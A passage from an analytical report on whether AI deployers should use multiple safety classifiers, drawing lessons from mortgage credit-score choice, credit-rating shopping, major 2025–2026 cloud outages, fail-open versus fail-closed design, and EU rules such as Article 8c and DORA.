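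Using reports from two bureaus could also change the scores. Bank of America Securities found that this raises consumers' scores under either model, according to *Pennymac adopts VantageScore as bi-merge debate heats up* (Finkelstein, 2026). For example, if lenders could choose the two bureaus and average their scores, they could leave out whichever bureau gave the lowest score.

### From "both" to "either"

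Under the 2022 announcement, lenders would also have to supply two new scores, FICO 10T and VantageScore 4.0, with every loan they sold to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac. In January 2025 the agency postponed this plan indefinitely. That July it adopted an interim policy that lets lenders choose either Classic FICO or VantageScore 4.0 for each loan. FICO 10T will become a third option later.

Both policies add a second model, but they have opposite effects. Under the first, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac would see both scores and could charge more if either was low. Under the second, the lender can look at both scores and send only the higher one.

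For any two scores a and b, the higher one is

max(a, b) = (a + b + |a − b|) / 2.

A lender that picks the higher of two scores therefore gains half the gap between them, compared with using their average. Glowacki, Huff and Ludden (2025), in *“Lender choice” introduces a bias to default rates for mortgage underwriting*, averaged the scores on 45.2 million mortgages. Classic FICO averaged 755, VantageScore 765, and the higher of the two 775. The higher score was thus 15 points above the midpoint of 760, which implies an average gap of about 30 points between one borrower's two scores. If Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac received both scores and used the lower, the average would be about 745.

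The same borrowers thus average 775 under one policy and could average 745 under the other. Nobody has become more or less likely to repay, but the score now means something different, as the mortgages in one band show:

| Mortgages scoring 680 to 699 | Number | Share that defaulted |
|---|---|---|
| Using Classic FICO | 2,974,173 | 7.1% |
| Leave the band because VantageScore is higher | 1,779,530 | 5.5% |
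| Enter the band because VantageScore is higher | 624,839 | 9.3% |
| Using the higher of the two scores | 1,819,482 | 9.5% |

Glowacki and colleagues count a mortgage as a default if the borrower was ever 90 days late. The safer borrowers move up to higher bands and riskier ones replace them. Default rates rise by about 30% on average across the bands.

The second score does contain useful information. Among borrowers with a FICO score of 680 to 699, those with a VantageScore of 740 to 759 defaulted 4.9% of the time, compared with 9.6% for those with a VantageScore below 700. A guarantor that saw both scores could charge the first group less. If it saw only the VantageScore, it would treat the first group like everyone else with a score of 740 to 759, although borrowers with FICO scores in that range defaulted only 3.0% of the time.

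Because Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac charge lower fees for higher scores, they would collect less money for the same risk. Glowacki and colleagues cite an estimate by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, that lender choice would reduce the two companies' guarantee fees by 10% to 13%. The companies could raise fees to make up the difference, but then borrowers whose two scores were the same would pay more without benefiting from the choice.

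In a comment to the housing agency, Schnare (2018) had already warned that letting lenders choose the credit score could start a "race to the bottom" towards whichever score gave the highest result. FICO made a similar objection in its 2025 *Statement on FHFA’s Interim Lender Choice Policy, announced Tuesday July 15th*, though it also stood to lose customers.

VantageScore, an equally interested party, replies in *Mortgage Credit Score Competition vs. the Myth of "Credit Score Gaming"* that competition doesn't change a borrower's underlying risk, and that two sound models needn't give the same person the same score. Both points are true, but neither addresses the objection, which is about the lender choosing between the scores after seeing them.

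Glowacki and colleagues assumed that lenders always pick the higher score, so their figures are closer to an upper limit than a forecast. But lenders do have a reason to pick the higher score, and they can get both. The three bureaus have offered a free VantageScore with each FICO score, and the lender Pennymac requires both scores for loans it buys from smaller lenders. An executive at another large lender, United Wholesale Mortgage, described borrowers with a FICO score of 642 and a VantageScore of 708.

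Until the end of September 2026, lenders had to subtract 20 points from a VantageScore before working out the fee, so 708 counted as 688. The deduction limited how much lenders could gain by choosing VantageScore, so that choice became more valuable when the deduction ended on October 1.

Some borrowers do benefit from a second scoring model. Rocket Mortgage says customers who saved money by using VantageScore saved an average of $1,600 at closing. A second model may also help people who couldn't have gotten a mortgage with Classic FICO alone, an example of the exclusion by a shared algorithm discussed earlier. Past loan records can't show how often those people would repay, since most of them never got a loan.

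### When rating agencies shared an error

A mortgage lender that chooses which credit score to use and then sells the loan is in much the same position as a bond issuer that chooses its rating agency. Each wants a favourable score or rating, and someone else bears most of the loss if it is wrong.

Three agencies, Moody's, S&P and Fitch, dominate bond ratings. Before 2008 they gave their highest grade to many securities banks had built from risky mortgages. Securities built this way can be safer than the mortgages behind them. Suppose two mortgages each have a 10% chance of default, and a bank sells a security that loses money only if both default. If the defaults are independent, the security has a 1% chance of loss. *The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) uses a similar illustration.

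The chance of loss depends heavily on how correlated the defaults are. The formula for two classifiers both missing a harmful request also applies here. At a correlation of 0.4, it gives a 4.6% chance of loss, compared with 1% if defaults were independent. Mortgages are especially likely to default together when house prices fall nationwide. The agencies' models relied heavily on data from years without such a fall, so they underestimated the correlation.

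Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006, according to the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *The Financial Crisis Inquiry Report* (2011). Moody's had rated nearly 19,000 securities backed by subprime mortgages before it developed a model for them. A second rating from S&P would have given investors little protection, because S&P had also underestimated how far house prices could fall together.

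### How shopping inflates honest ratings

An issuer can also ask several agencies for a preliminary opinion and hire the one that gives the best grade. This practice, called rating shopping, can inflate published ratings even if every agency is honest.

Suppose a bond deserves an A. Each agency independently has a 50% chance of rating it correctly, a 25% chance of rating it one grade too high, and a 25% chance of rating it one grade too low. An issuer that asks n agencies and publishes only the highest rating will get too high a grade with probability 1 − 0.75ⁿ. If the issuer must publish two ratings and investors go by the lower one, the bond will get too high a grade only if at least two agencies rate it too high.

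| Agencies the issuer asks | Best rating is too high | Lower of the best two is too high |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 44% | 6% |
| 3 | 58% | 16% |
| 5 | 76% | 37% |
| 10 | 94% | 76% |

Requiring two ratings helps a great deal when there are only a few agencies. But as the number of agencies grows, the issuer becomes more likely to find two that are too generous. Encouraging new agencies can therefore undo some of the protection that a two-rating rule provides, unless the issuer has to publish every opinion it receives.

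*Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) models this process and shows that shopping becomes more rewarding as securities become more complex, because honest agencies disagree more about them. Investors can allow for the resulting bias if they know how many opinions an issuer sought, but not if they take the published rating at face value.

The evidence from before 2008 is mixed. *The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2010) found that securities rated by only one agency were more likely to be downgraded later, as one would expect if issuers had hidden less favourable opinions. But *Rating Shopping or Catering?* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2013) found that, among securities assembled from pieces of other securities, those rated AAA by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated AAA by only one of them.

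Griffin and colleagues offer a different explanation, which they call catering. They found that an agency was more likely to raise a rating above its own model's result when its competitor had more lenient assumptions. Unlike shopping, which only hides some agencies' opinions, catering changes the opinions themselves. A second rating offers little protection against catering if both agencies compete for the same issuer's business.

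### What happened as Fitch grew

In *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) tested how competition affected ratings of ordinary corporate bonds. Moody's and S&P had dominated that market for years before Fitch became a serious third competitor. Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others, so Becker and Milbourn used its share of ratings in each industry and year to measure how much competition the two older agencies faced.

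Where Fitch had a larger market share, ratings from Moody's and S&P were higher, less closely correlated with the interest rates that investors demanded, and worse at predicting which companies would default. The last two results matter because higher ratings alone could mean that companies had become safer.

But Fitch did not gain customers at random. If it grew fastest in industries that had higher ratings for some other reason, its share would be linked to high ratings without having caused them. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) raised this objection in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* and found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings after adjusting for unobserved differences between industries. Their result casts real doubt on the finding that competition inflated corporate ratings.

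Bongaerts, Cremers and Goetzmann (2012) studied why companies buy a third credit rating. In *Tiebreaker*, they found that Fitch's rating mattered mainly when Moody's and S&P put a bond on opposite sides of the line between investment grade and junk, which many investors' rules depend on. Those rules commonly use the lower rating when a bond has two and the middle rating when it has three. The middle rating can't be below the lower of the original two, so adding Fitch could help such a company and couldn't hurt it. They found little sign that the third rating gave investors new information about the risk of default.

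Competition had a better effect when the new competitor had different customers. Egan-Jones is a rating agency that investors pay. In *Can Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies Improve the Information Quality of Issuer-Paid Rating Agencies?*, Xia (2014) compared S&P's ratings of companies before and after Egan-Jones began covering them, and found that S&P's ratings became more responsive to credit risk. An issuer could not suppress Egan-Jones's rating by declining to pay for it, so a generous rating from S&P risked looking wrong in public.

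### Europe's two-rating rule

The European Union responded to the crisis by requiring a second rating for structured products, such as securities built from mortgages. Under Article 8c, which Regulation 462/2013 added to the law on rating agencies, an issuer that wants a rating for such a product must hire at least two agencies that work independently of each other and don't belong to the same group.

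Article 8d is meant to help smaller rating agencies. An issuer that plans to hire two or more agencies must consider at least one with no more than 10% of the market, if a suitable one exists. The issuer can choose not to hire one, but must record this.

The rules have not visibly ended the big three's dominance. The three agencies kept around nine-tenths of the EU's rating revenue in the years after the change, according to the European Securities and Markets Authority, which supervises them. That figure covers every kind of rating, so it could hide gains by smaller agencies in structured products. Officials who carried out early reviews considered it too soon to judge the rules' full effect, so there is little basis for saying that the rules made ratings more accurate. A 2017 law on securitisation kept the two-rating requirement but changed its wording to refer to "securitisation instruments".

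Article 8c makes it harder for an issuer to rely on one unusually generous agency. But the issuer still chooses and pays both agencies, as the polluting plants in Gujarat chose and paid their auditors. EU law partly addresses this by requiring agencies to disclose the structured products that issuers submit to them for a preliminary rating, so investors can see when an agency looked at a product but wasn't hired.

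A company with two safety classifiers could likewise use them in opposite ways. If each independently misses 10% of harmful requests, blocking everything that either one flags lets only 1% of harmful requests through, as shown earlier. But if the company can choose which verdict to follow and always chooses to answer, 19% get through, compared with 10% for a single classifier. It could still truthfully tell a regulator that it had bought two classifiers.

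## What do cloud outages show about shared dependence?

Companies that buy from different suppliers can still fail together because those suppliers often depend on the same cloud or run the same software. Even a reliable backup helps much less if some of the faults that stop the main system also stop the backup. The large outages of 2025 and 2026 show how this happens, and one of them began in a machine-learning filter.

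### Cloudflare's bot detector

Cloudflare carries traffic between websites and their visitors and screens it for attacks. One of its filters uses a machine-learning model to score every request, and a low score means the visitor is probably a bot. Website owners can block visitors with low scores.

A file lists the traits, or features, that the model should look at. Cloudflare rebuilds this file every five minutes and sends it to its whole network so that the filter keeps up with new bots. On November 18, 2025, a change to database permissions filled the file with duplicate entries, as the company's chief executive explained in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025). The duplicates pushed the number of features from the usual 60 or so past the software's limit of 200.

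Cloudflare was moving customers to a new version of its traffic software, and the two versions failed differently. The new one crashed, so visitors saw an error page. The old one kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, so websites that blocked bots also blocked large numbers of real people. Customers on the old version who didn't use the scores were not affected.

Most traffic was flowing again after about three hours. Only part of the database had the new permissions, so each new file could be good or bad. The network kept recovering and failing again, which led engineers to suspect an attack at first. Many customers couldn't change their own settings during the outage because Cloudflare's login page used Turnstile, its test for telling people from bots, which had also failed.

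Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), the company's plan for preventing a repeat, concludes that traffic should have passed with a default classification when the bot detector failed. That would have prevented the error pages, but it would not necessarily have helped customers on the old version, where the detector returned a wrong score instead of failing.

### The firewall change

Cloudflare had another outage on December 5, 2025, while protecting customers from a newly disclosed flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. Cloudflare's web firewall reads the contents of incoming requests and blocks those that look like attacks. To catch attacks on React, engineers began increasing how much of each request the firewall could hold for inspection, from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte.

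Cloudflare released this change gradually, but an internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size, so the company turned the tool off. The instruction to turn it off reached every server within seconds and exposed a bug that had been in the old version of the traffic software for years. Websites that ran on that version and used Cloudflare's standard firewall rules returned errors for about 25 minutes. These sites accounted for 28% of the company's web traffic, according to Cloudflare (2025).

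The new version didn't have the bug, although it had done worse than the old one in November. Running both versions was a temporary stage in a migration rather than a safety measure, but it limited the damage each time.

The larger inspection limit caused a surge in false positives, and Cloudflare withdrew it for paying customers, according to its *Updating the WAF maximum payload values* (2025). On two of the paid plans, the firewall went back to scanning only the first 8 kilobytes of a request. Those customers had fewer visitors wrongly blocked but less protection against attacks hidden beyond that point.

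### Separate suppliers, one outage

On June 12, 2025, Google Cloud went down worldwide for about three hours. Two weeks earlier, Google had added code to the system that checks whether customers are within their usage limits. It released the code region by region, as CrowdStrike said it should have done with its own update, but nothing triggered the faulty part during the rollout. Then someone entered a policy with blank fields, which Google's systems copied around the world within seconds. The code could not handle the blanks and crashed repeatedly in every region, according to Google's incident report, quoted in Willison (2025).

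Google's outage disrupted its customers' services almost at once. The outage began at 17:49 UTC, according to Google. GitLab, which hosts software projects, had problems from 17:50, according to its *Incident Review* (2025). Cloudflare declared an incident at 17:52, and its outage lasted 2 hours and 28 minutes.

Many Cloudflare products read their settings from a storage service called Workers KV, which kept its central data with an outside cloud provider. Cloudflare's report, *Cloudflare service outage June 12, 2025* (Hartman and Desai, 2025), doesn't name the provider, but ThousandEyes, a network monitoring company, identified it as Google Cloud. Cloudflare competes with Google in some cloud services, so a customer might reasonably have treated the two as separate suppliers.

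The failure disrupted AI services at both Google and Cloudflare. Google's list of affected products includes the service through which businesses use its Gemini models (Google, 2025). Every request to Workers AI, which runs AI models on Cloudflare's machines, also failed. A deployer that used Gemini for its chatbot and a guard model on Workers AI as its filter would have lost both in the same afternoon, even though they came from different suppliers.

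Amazon's outage of October 19 and 20, 2025, lasted about 14.5 hours and began with a fault in a system designed for redundancy. Amazon runs three independent copies of a program that updates the internet addresses of its database service, DynamoDB. In Northern Virginia, one copy was running unusually late and overwrote a new list of addresses with an old one. Another copy then deleted the old list as out of date, which left no addresses. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) explains that the program couldn't repair this itself, so engineers had to.

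Amazon restored the database in under three hours. But the system that starts new virtual machines depended on it and had built up a backlog too large to clear, so customers had trouble starting machines until the next afternoon. The outage affected most Amazon services in the company's most popular region (InfoQ, 2025) and disrupted the messaging app Signal for hours (heise online, *AWS Outage*, 2025).

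Hosting in another region didn't always protect customers from the outage. For about an hour and a half, some customers of Redshift, Amazon's data warehouse, couldn't run queries in any region because the software looked up their user groups in Northern Virginia.

### A cable fault in London

On October 20, 2026, a fault in an underground cable cut the power to a Google data centre in London. The site had two mains feeds, backup batteries and diesel generators. Engineers had disconnected one feed for repairs, so the building was running on the other when it failed.

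The generators should have started within minutes. The site had a main controller and a standby to start them, but both ran the same logic and used the same sensors. Those sensors were on the supplier's side of the disconnected switch, where the wire was still live, so both controllers detected a working supply and neither started the generators. The batteries ran out, and the disruption lasted 6 hours and 8 minutes, according to Google Cloud (2026).

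Google divides its London region into three zones so that customers can move to another when one fails. When one zone did fail, many customers tried to move at once. If three zones carry equal loads, losing one raises the load on each of the others by half. Some attempts to move failed because the remaining zones lacked capacity, and some customers who had never used the failed zone saw errors or delays.

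Classifier vendors could face the same shortage. Suppose one vendor handles 60% of all requests and another handles 20%. If the larger vendor goes down and its customers all use the smaller one as their backup, the smaller vendor's traffic quadruples within minutes.

### November 2026

Seven large organisations had outages within a week in November 2026. The table is based on the Associated Press story *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), except for the details of Microsoft's outage.

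| Date | Organisation | What failed | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 12 | Microsoft | Email, Teams, Copilot and other services | Hidden Windows defect, exposed by heavy load |
| November 13 | Federal Aviation Administration | US departures, for more than four hours | Network malfunction |
| November 16 | JPMorgan Chase | Some payments, which arrived late | Software bug |
| November 16 | United Airlines | Departures, which left late | None |
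| November 17 | Apple | App Store, Apple Music, AppleCare | Internal update |
| November 17 | Marriott | Sign-ins | "Technical issue" |
| November 17 | National Security Agency | A classified internal network | Security patching |

(The Associated Press dates Microsoft's outage to November 11.)

The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were connected or that a cyberattack had caused them. Chance could explain much of the clustering. If organisations of this size average two such outages a week, a week with seven should occur about once every four years; if they average four, it should occur about once every nine weeks. Reporters probably also pay more attention to small outages after a big one.

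Outages with separate immediate causes can still be linked, though more weakly. The director of national intelligence attributed the National Security Agency's outage to patches for flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. AI had helped to find those flaws. When a widely used tool has a dangerous flaw, thousands of organisations rush to patch it at the same time, and some of the patches go wrong, so outages cluster.

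A Microsoft 365 outage reached 74 countries, according to *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026), and cut off email for almost 24 hours (Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage*, 2026). Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) says the defect caused no harm until planned maintenance, extra traffic from Teams and North America's busiest hours coincided, a combination the company considers normal. The outage also disrupted Microsoft's security product, Defender, and Purview, which helps customers protect sensitive data, so businesses that bought both email and protection from Microsoft had trouble with both.

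### How much downtime a filter adds

Suppose a chatbot and its classifier each work 99.9% of the time and fail independently. Each is down for about 8.8 hours a year. If the chatbot fails closed, users get answers only when both are working, which is 0.999 × 0.999, or about 99.8% of the time. The service is then down for about 17.5 hours a year, and the classifier accounts for half of that.

A backup classifier should nearly eliminate the filter's half of the downtime. If the backup is also up 99.9% of the time and fails independently of the first, both will be down together for about 30 seconds a year.

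Real backups share some faults with the systems they back up. Reliability engineers describe this with the beta factor, β, the share of a component's failures that also take out its backup. If each classifier is down for a fraction u of the time, the fraction of time when both are down is roughly

βu + [(1 − β)u]².

The first term covers faults that hit both classifiers, and the second covers separate faults that happen to overlap. With u at 0.1%, the formula gives:

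| Share of outages that hit both (β) | Time with no classifier, per year |
|---|---|
| 0% | about 30 seconds |
| 1% | 6 minutes |
| 10% | 53 minutes |
| 50% | 4.4 hours |
| 100% | 8.8 hours |

At a β of 10%, the backup still removes nine-tenths of the filter's downtime, but the remaining downtime is about a hundred times what it would be with an independent backup. A third classifier exposed to the same common faults would prevent only another 25 seconds of downtime a year, so it would be better to find the dependencies that the first two share and separate them.

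For the London controllers, β was close to 100% for this kind of fault because they ran the same logic on the same readings. Deployers can't easily estimate β for two classifiers, because vendors publish reports on their largest outages, which are the most likely to affect many services, and rarely on small ones. A β taken from published reports would therefore be too high.

The formula also assumes that the deployer switches to the backup instantly. If a classifier fails ten times a year and the deployer takes five minutes to notice and switch each time, that adds 50 minutes of downtime a year, about as much as a β of 10% adds. Automatic switching can remove most of this delay without a change of vendor.

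### Letting everything through or nothing

A chatbot that fails open avoids downtime caused by filter outages, but runs unfiltered during those outages. In the earlier million-request example, with 0.1% of requests harmful, failing closed turns away about 1,100 harmless requests for each harmful one, counting only harmless requests the classifier would have allowed and harmful ones it would have caught.

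Failing closed makes sense only if a miss is at least that many times as bad as turning away a harmless user. Earlier, this ratio was 9 for a joke-writing app, 99 for a pharmacy and 999 for a seller of laboratory equipment. By this rule all three should fail open, although the equipment seller is only just below the threshold.

The answer changes if people with harmful requests learn that the filter is off:

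| Harmful share during the outage | Harmless requests turned away per extra harmful one stopped | Who should fail closed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,099 | None of the three |
| 1% | 109 | Equipment seller |
| 10% | 10 | Equipment seller and pharmacy |

A shared classifier makes such a surge more likely. When a vendor's public status page reports an outage, anyone who knows which products fail open also knows which ones are unprotected. With separate classifiers, an attacker would have to discover each outage individually. Failing closed also hurts users more when the classifier is shared, because the chatbots they might switch to are refusing all requests too.

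Cloudflare had to make this choice for several products during the June 2025 outage. Access, which controls who can enter a company's internal systems, failed closed and rejected every login that depended on a person's identity. Gateway, which enforces companies' rules on web browsing, also failed closed, so that nobody could get around the rules. But Cloudflare switched off part of Turnstile's checking so that visitors could reach websites. Turnstile could still detect bots, though attackers might have been able to reuse old proof that they had passed the test. The different choices make sense because letting a stranger into a company's internal systems is usually worse than letting a bot read a web page.

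In November 2026, aviation officials stopped departures nationwide rather than accept a possible increase in risk. The FAA's *Nationwide Ground Stop* describes the order as made "out of an abundance of caution". The order delayed more than 10,000 flights (Konkel, 2026, *Legacy tech issue led to FAA’s nationwide ground stop*). A collision would be so much worse than a delay that even a small increase in risk can justify stopping departures.

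Deployers also have options between failing open and failing closed. A news site can hold comments until its classifier returns, since a three-hour delay matters little for a comment. A chatbot can't delay its replies that long, but it could keep answering low-risk questions, such as those about opening hours, and refuse riskier ones, such as those about medicines. Its deployer could also run a small guard model on its own machines until the vendor recovers. After its outages, Cloudflare decided to fall back on the last good settings where it could and otherwise pass traffic unscored. It said some services would probably let customers choose between failing open and closed.

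Customers can also fail open by hand. A website that routes its traffic around Cloudflare during an outage becomes reachable again, but loses Cloudflare's firewall and bot detector until someone reverses the change. After the November 2025 outage, Krebs on Security (2025) published questions for companies that had bypassed Cloudflare, such as who had approved emergency routing changes and whether temporary workarounds had become permanent.

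### When the filter answers wrongly

A rule for failing open or closed takes effect only when a deployer's software recognises a failure. Amazon's customer support site had a rule to skip an account check if the check failed. In October 2025, the site moved to another region as planned, but the check returned invalid answers instead of failing, so the site locked out legitimate customers for almost three hours. Cloudflare's bot scores of zero caused a similar problem.

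Deployers can catch some of these faults by monitoring how many requests their classifier blocks. In the million-request example, it blocks about 38 every five minutes. If that number jumps to 3,000 or drops to zero, something has almost certainly broken, and the software could automatically switch to a backup.

This alarm would miss a fault in which the classifier stopped catching harmful requests but kept wrongly blocking harmless ones at the same rate. Only about three of those 38 blocked requests are harmful, so the count would fall to about 35, well within its normal variation. To notice this fault, a deployer would have to test the classifier every few minutes on requests known to be harmful.

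### Do companies with two clouds recover better?

Cloudflare's storage service has an unusually detailed record because the company ran it on two outside clouds, then on one, and then added a second again. *Redesigning Workers KV for increased availability and faster performance*, by Robinson and Trautmann, describes what happened at each stage.

From 2018, Workers KV saved every item with two cloud providers. If an item wasn't in its cache, Workers KV could request it from both and use the first response, so the service kept working when one provider was slow or down.

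The arrangement was hard to maintain. The providers had different limits, interfaces and ways of failing, and their copies of the data kept getting out of sync. Early in 2025, Cloudflare dropped one of them to simplify the system, knowing that this increased the risk. It planned to build its own replacement, but the remaining provider went down in June, before the replacement was ready.

Cloudflare could not easily return to the provider it had dropped, because it had dismantled the equipment for using two providers and the code no longer worked with the rest of the system. That provider had also been unreliable. Engineers instead built a second data store on Cloudflare's own machines, copied the data to it and slowly moved traffic over. They had to reverse one step because users sometimes got an old value just after saving a new one. Once the second store was running, they could switch everything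 to it within minutes.

In November 2025, many requests to Workers KV never reached the data because they had to pass through traffic software that the bot detector had crashed. Having two working data stores would not have prevented this.

Backups helped some customers in other outages, but not all. In October 2025, Amazon customers who kept copies of their databases in other regions could keep using those copies, though they fell behind the data in Northern Virginia. In London a year later, some customers with backups found no spare capacity in the neighbouring zones. These cases suggest that a second location or supplier helps when it is already running and has spare capacity. They can't show how much better companies with several clouds do on average, which would require a comparison with similar companies that use only one.

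A second classifier should be cheaper to maintain than a second data store. Most of Cloudflare's difficulties came from keeping two copies of changing data in sync, whereas a classifier can usually classify each request without data from earlier ones. The deployer would still have to set separate thresholds and pay for both services.

An unused backup classifier could decay as Cloudflare's old code did. Its password might expire, or the vendor might retrain the model and make the deployer's threshold obsolete. A deployer can guard against this by sending the backup a small share of its ordinary traffic. If it handles a million requests a day, 1% would give the backup 10,000 to classify, enough to reveal a broken connection or a sudden change in the share it blocks.

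## Would requiring more than one classifier make sense?

Requiring every deployer to use two classifiers would probably impose burdens that outweigh the benefits. Requiring a tested backup is easier to defend, at least for products that can't safely run unfiltered. Neither rule would do much about blind spots that most vendors share, and nobody yet publishes measurements of how large those are.

A "diversity requirement" could mean any of four rules, which address different faults. The cost estimates below use the earlier example of a chatbot with a million requests a day and assume a classifier costs 20 cents per thousand requests, or $200 a day.

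### Two classifiers on every request

Requiring more than one classifier addresses harmful requests that one classifier misses and another would catch. In the earlier example, with a correlation of 0.4 between the classifiers' errors, the second one caught 54 more harmful requests a day. The second classifier costs $200 a day, so each extra catch costs about $3.70 and comes with about 110 wrongly blocked requests.

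The deployer could also catch more harmful requests by lowering the threshold on its existing classifier. That wrongly blocked about 200 requests per extra catch, so adding a second classifier was the better choice. But if the two classifiers' misses have a correlation of 0.7 and their false positives are independent, the second classifier wrongly blocks about 366 requests per extra catch, and lowering the threshold is both cheaper and more accurate. Requiring every deployer to use a second classifier would therefore force some into the worse option.

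Running both classifiers at the same time adds only a small delay, because the user waits only for the slower one. If each takes more than half a second on 5% of requests, independently of the other, the pair takes that long on almost 10%.

The rule would also have to state what happens when one of the two classifiers is down. If the chatbot must then refuse every request, classifier outages will stop it twice as often. If it can keep running with the other classifier, the rule also provides a backup. Either way, harmful requests that are hard for both classifiers to detect still get through, and more harmless requests are blocked.

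### A tested backup

A backup classifier protects against outages and the withdrawal of a service. It also protects against a bad update, provided that someone notices the fault and switches. It does not reduce blind spots or over-blocking while the main classifier is in use.

Keeping a second classifier as a backup costs much less than running two classifiers on everything. Sending the backup 1% of ordinary traffic, to check that it still works, costs about $2 a day. This adds no delay and no false positives if the deployer records the backup's verdicts without acting on them. Most of the expense is the engineering time to connect the second classifier and set its thresholds.

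Regulators would need to know which backup vendors deployers had chosen, because if most had chosen the same one, it could run out of capacity in the first large outage.

### A cap on market share

A cap limits how many deployers one fault can affect. In the earlier example, 100 deployers shared one vendor and all failed together about once every 100 days. If a 25% cap divides them equally among four vendors that are just as reliable and fail independently, 25 deployers fail together about once every 25 days, and all 100 fail together about once in 100 million days. An average of one deployer fails per day in both cases, so the cap helps only if the harm grows faster than the number of deployers that fail.

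Capping each vendor's share of traffic adds no delay and no second bill, but it can force deployers to use a worse classifier. If the best vendor misses 5% of harmful requests and its rivals miss 10%, limiting the best one to a quarter of the traffic raises the average miss rate from 5% to 8.75%. False positives could rise in the same way.

A cap would also be hard to enforce. Regulators would have to decide whether to count customers, requests or revenue, and they couldn't easily count deployers that download a guard model and run it privately.

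### A minimum level of independence

The last rule would require a deployer's two classifiers to pass a test of how much their errors overlap. For example, the second might have to catch at least half of the harmful requests that the first misses. This would address the main weakness of the two-classifier rule, but it would not address outages and would add the cost of testing.

Testing for independence takes many harmful examples, and more as classifiers improve. If the first classifier misses 10% of them and the second catches about half of those misses, measuring the second classifier's catch rate to within 5 percentage points takes about 380 misses, and so about 3,800 harmful examples. If the first classifier misses only 1%, it takes about 38,000.

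Vendors could also pass the test with a useless product. A program that blocked half of all requests at random would catch half of what any other classifier missed, and its errors would be independent of that classifier's. But it would also block half of all harmless requests, so the rule would need to limit false positives.

### Why deployers may choose too little variety

The economic argument for requiring more than one classifier is that a deployer ignores some of the risk its choice creates for others, which economists call an externality.

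Suppose that when k chatbots fail together, the users of each suffer k units of harm, because they have fewer other places to turn. The total harm is then k². Nine deployers with one chatbot each use the same vendor, and a tenth is choosing between that vendor and a separate one that fails equally often. If it chooses the separate vendor, one failure of each vendor causes a total of 81 + 1 = 82 units of harm. If it joins the nine, one failure of the shared vendor causes 100. The newcomer's own users bear 9 of the 18 extra units, and the other deployers' users bear the other 9. Even a deployer that cared about its own users as much as they care about themselves would count only half of the extra harm. It would therefore join if the shared vendor saved it the equivalent of 12 units, even though joining adds 18 units of harm.

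Attackers add to the effect because a flaw in a classifier is worth more to them when more deployers use it. In the earlier example, a fraudster spends $5,000 to find a flaw and gains $1,000 from access to each service. The search isn't profitable when five deployers share a classifier, but it becomes profitable when a sixth adopts it. The sixth deployer exposes the other five to attack without having to compensate them.

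But sharing a classifier also has benefits that a deployer ignores. Each new customer helps pay for repairs and shows the vendor more attacks, which makes the classifier better for everyone else. Nobody has measured whether these benefits outweigh the added risk. Even if they don't, a regulator could make deployers account for the risk without requiring a second classifier, for example through liability for harm or a fee on the largest vendors.

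### What counting brands would reward

A rule that counts vendors would be the simplest to enforce, but deployers could comply without gaining any protection. For example, a deployer that ran Llama Guard 3 8B on its own machines and bought Cloudflare's filter, which uses the same model, would have two vendors but only one classifier.

A deployer that cared only about compliance could also buy the cheapest second classifier and set its threshold so high that it almost never blocked anything. That would avoid extra false positives and satisfy an inspector who looked only at the contracts. Demand from such buyers would help keep weak products on the market. Vendors that every deployer had to buy from would also have less reason to compete on price, as happened with the three credit bureaus.

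Variety can also slow the repair of a known flaw. Suppose an attack works on four vendors' classifiers, and each vendor takes an average of 10 days to fix it, with repair times that follow an exponential distribution. The last of the four finishes after about 21 days on average, so someone who needs only one unprotected service can use the attack for about twice as long as if everyone shared one classifier. If every deployer instead runs two of the classifiers on each request, each deployer is protected when the faster of its two vendors finishes, after about 5 days on average. The objection therefore applies much less when each company uses several classifiers than when different companies use different ones.

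A more general problem is that requiring more than one classifier would spread expertise more thinly. A deployer's safety team would have to understand two sets of categories, scores and weaknesses. If four vendors split the revenue that would otherwise go to one, each could afford fewer people to look for flaws.

Small firms would pay the most in proportion to their size. For a firm with 10,000 requests a day, running a second classifier costs about $730 a year. If connecting and tuning it takes $8,000 of an engineer's time, a company with a hundred times the traffic would pay the same $8,000. Exempting small firms would solve this, but they may be the most likely to accept a default classifier, so many of them could still depend on one vendor.

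### How Europe regulates banks' suppliers

Financial regulators have faced a similar problem, because many banks depend on the same few cloud companies. The EU responded with the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. It requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to examine their dependence on technology suppliers, but not to use a second supplier.

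Before signing a contract for an important function, a firm must consider whether the supplier would be hard to replace and whether it would be relying repeatedly on the same or closely connected suppliers (Advisera's *Article 29*). Firms "may" also define a strategy of using several vendors, but the law doesn't require one (text published by the law firm Hannes Snellman).

Legislators considered caps but rejected them because rigid limits might hinder business and restrict firms' freedom to choose their contracts, according to the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. They judged caps not appropriate "at this stage", which leaves room for them later.

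Under DORA, contracts for important functions must require the supplier to warn the firm of developments that could seriously impair the service, test its own contingency plans, and keep providing the service for a transition period while the firm moves elsewhere. Similar terms would help a deployer whose classifier vendor was about to retire its product.

DORA also lets the three European financial supervisors designate suppliers as critical. According to Advisera's *CDR 2024-1502 Article 2*, a supplier passes an initial test if the firms that rely on it for important functions make up at least 10% of some category of financial firm, both by number and by assets. Supervisors then consider how hard the supplier would be to replace. They also count firms that depend on it through a subcontractor. A similar count for safety classifiers would include businesses that use Microsoft's classifier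 through UiPath.

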